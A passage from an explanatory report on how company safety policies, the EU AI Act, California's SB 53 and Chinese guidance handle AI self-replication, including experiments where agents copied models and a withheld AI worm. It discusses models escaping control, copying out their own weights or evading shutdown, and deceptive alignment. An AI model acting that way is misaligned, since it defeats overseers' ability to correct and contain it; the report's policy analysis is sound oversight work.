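Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February, dropped the checkpoint too. Its thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems with access to sensitive assets, and automated research. Version 3.4, from July, still has no threshold for replication. The sabotage threshold comes closest, but in the near term it mostly concerns models that AI companies use internally, not a model running on stolen machines. Anthropic now has to publish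 a risk report every three to six months, which must cover the listed threats and can also cover replication.

### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

When it released version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic (2026) argued that tests often couldn't establish whether a model had passed a threshold, and that one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. These are reasons for rewriting the whole policy, and Anthropic didn't explain in the announcement why it removed the checkpoint.

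In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund focus on a broader change, which is that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptable. They worry that this makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a dangerous model. But they came to see the update more favourably, because Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep.

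The critique *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* points out that the 2023 policy was about "containment", which included the risk of a model copying out its own weights, whereas version 2.0 was only about security. Apart from the note in brackets, version 2.0 did not address a model's escape. In *Responsible Scaling*, the think tank IAPS objects that the original threshold's pass mark of 50% is "difficult to quantify in terms of societal risk".

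That objection supports Anthropic's decision to drop the original threshold, which mostly measured general technical skill. But Anthropic's explanation doesn't address why there is no higher threshold. In 2023, it promised to define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model, and replication in the real world was one of its three guesses at what ASL-4 would involve. In March 2025, it dropped the general commitment to define the next level in advance.

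The change has probably made little difference to the security of Anthropic's weights so far, because the company had already activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, mainly because of chemical and biological weapons. But the public has lost a commitment about what Anthropic would do if one of its models could survive on its own outside the company. Anthropic still studies the danger. It published its warning about household devices in October 2026, eight months after it dropped the checkpoint.

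### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from December 2023, included model autonomy among its tracked risks. A model that could survive and replicate in the wild with minimal human instruction would get the highest rating, "critical". OpenAI committed not to develop a model further if it was still rated critical after safeguards.

In April 2025, OpenAI moved "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation" to a new group, Research Categories. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes the group as abilities that could cause severe harm but don't yet meet the company's criteria for tracking. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a tracked risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI said it was working on threat models and tests for the Research Categories.

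Researchers have since measured large parts of replication, so it would be hard to exclude replication today on the grounds that it can't be measured. Its severity is more debatable, because a copy does little harm unless it carries a payload or there are many copies.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) still tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that replicates by breaking into well-protected machines would probably reach the cybersecurity threshold first, but one that rents servers with money it has earned might not reach any threshold.

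OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* covers loss of control, which it defines as being unable to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A model that copied itself to avoid shutdown would fit this definition, but one that was merely able to copy itself on request would not.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 had a threshold for a model that could acquire resources and use them to run additional copies of itself on rented hardware. This description fits an agent that pays for computing power better than one that steals it. The February 2025 version had no autonomy category, but it added a section on deceptive alignment, which concerns models that might deliberately undermine human control.

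Anthropic removed replication as an automatic trigger in October 2024 and OpenAI did so in April 2025, both before the oldest Claude model in Palisade's comparison came out in May 2025. Live in the Future's *AI Self-Replication Jumped from 6% to 81% in One Year* is therefore wrong to claim that both companies relaxed their rules during the same twelve months in which Palisade's success rates rose. Only the removal of Anthropic's checkpoint falls within that period. A fairer complaint is that Anthropic had not restored a threshold by July 2026, two months after Palisade published its results.

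### Public statements and laws

Self-replication also appears in a statement by scientists, in EU law and the code that accompanies it, and in Chinese government guidance. A California law covers part of the same danger without naming it. These texts differ greatly in legal force:

| Text | What it covers | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing statement, International Dialogues on AI Safety, 2024 | Names self-replication as a red line | Nobody |
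| EU AI Act, recital 110 | Names self-replication as a possible systemic risk | Nobody directly, but it helps courts interpret the law |
| EU AI Act, article 55 | Systemic risks in general | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models on the EU market |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | Names self-replication as a possible source of loss of control | Companies that sign it |
| California's SB 53 | A model that evades its developer's or user's control | Developers of the largest models |
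| China's AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024 | Names self-replication as a possible future risk | Nobody |

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together Chinese and Western scientists. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and others signed the group's Beijing statement in March 2024. Its first red line is that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval ...". The red line also covers building new systems of similar or greater ability.

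The wording concerns capability, so a model that copies itself only when told to could still cross the line if it needs no help. On a literal reading, the Qwen agents in the Fudan and Palisade experiments crossed it. Claude probably didn't, because the Qwen model it installed was neither a copy of Claude nor as capable. The line is hard to enforce because copying an agent is mostly ordinary system administration, and a developer can't easily remove that ability without making the agent worse at useful work. Restricting which machines and credentials the agent can use is more practical.

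Recital 110 of the EU AI Act mentions the risk of models making copies of themselves. Live in the Future overlooks this recital when it claims that the Act does not specifically address self-replication, though the claim is true of the Act's binding articles. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

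The code of practice gives providers one way to show that they meet these duties. Signatories must assess four risks, including loss of control, and the code lists self-replication as one possible cause of loss of control. If a model copies its own weights out of the provider's systems, the provider must report it within five days of finding out. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta declined. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act another way.

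SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades human control. OpenAI's definition of loss of control closely resembles the law's wording. Anthropic covers SB 53 in a separate compliance document, so its duties under the law don't depend on what it keeps in its scaling policy.

China's framework, which a national standards committee published in September 2024, warns that AI might one day acquire outside resources, replicate itself and seek power. It is guidance for developers and users. China's main binding rules on generative AI, the interim measures of 2023, don't mention self-replication.

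### Why these duties only partly cover downloaded models

A developer has the most control over an open-weight model before release, when it can test the model, train it to refuse, or decide not to publish the weights. In 2023, Anthropic acknowledged that further training could almost certainly remove a model's safeguards for less than 1% of the original training cost. It added that an ASL-3 model might be unable to pass the required safety tests if its weights were public.

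Developers who release a model for download can't recall the copies or see how people use them. Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies don't help, because they cover only those companies' models.

The EU AI Act can apply to the developer of an open-weight model, but the models that are easiest to copy may fall below its threshold for systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations. A model with 27 billion parameters would pass that threshold only after training on about 62 trillion tokens, using the usual estimate of six calculations per parameter per token. The European Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

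Another gap is that these duties fall on the model's provider, while the danger may come mostly from the harness, as in the Fudan and Toronto experiments. A developer could test a model in good faith and find that it can't replicate, yet the model might still do so in someone else's harness. Someone who retrains a model takes on a provider's duties only if the changes are large. The Commission's guidelines set the threshold at about a third of the original training computation, far more than it takes to remove refusals.

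Criminal law covers the person who releases a worm, regardless of which AI model the worm uses. In 1990, an American court convicted Robert Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for releasing a worm in 1988, and sentenced him to probation, community service and a fine. China's criminal law also punishes people who deliberately make and spread computer viruses.

### Publishing the code or withholding it

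Researchers who build a replicator also have to decide how much to publish. Guan and colleagues withheld their worm's code, the name of its model and details of its harness. They consulted Canadian authorities before publication and significantly altered the paper to leave out details that would help an attacker. They are working with the University of Toronto on a way for vetted researchers to request the code for defensive work.

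They published the findings because they think other groups, including criminals and state hackers, are probably doing similar work, and defenders need time to prepare. Withholding the code at least delays attackers who lack the time or skill to build a worm, though one could argue for releasing it because attackers may build their own anyway. Publishing the harness would also have given attackers the part they were most likely to be missing.

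However, this secrecy prevents other researchers from repeating the experiment, checking how much the harness contributed or testing whether the recommended defences stop this worm. The university could solve much of this problem by granting vetted access to enough independent groups.

Air and colleagues released Palisade's source code alongside their paper. They don't explain the decision in their announcement, but there is a good case for it, because other researchers can check the success rates, run the same test on new models and find out which defences work. The targets were easy and the harness was generic, so the code probably helps a skilled attacker less than the Toronto worm would.

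The main argument against releasing the code is that it may become more useful to attackers as models improve. Someone who downloads it today can connect it to a stronger model next year. Palisade can't take its code back, but the Toronto group can still release its own later.
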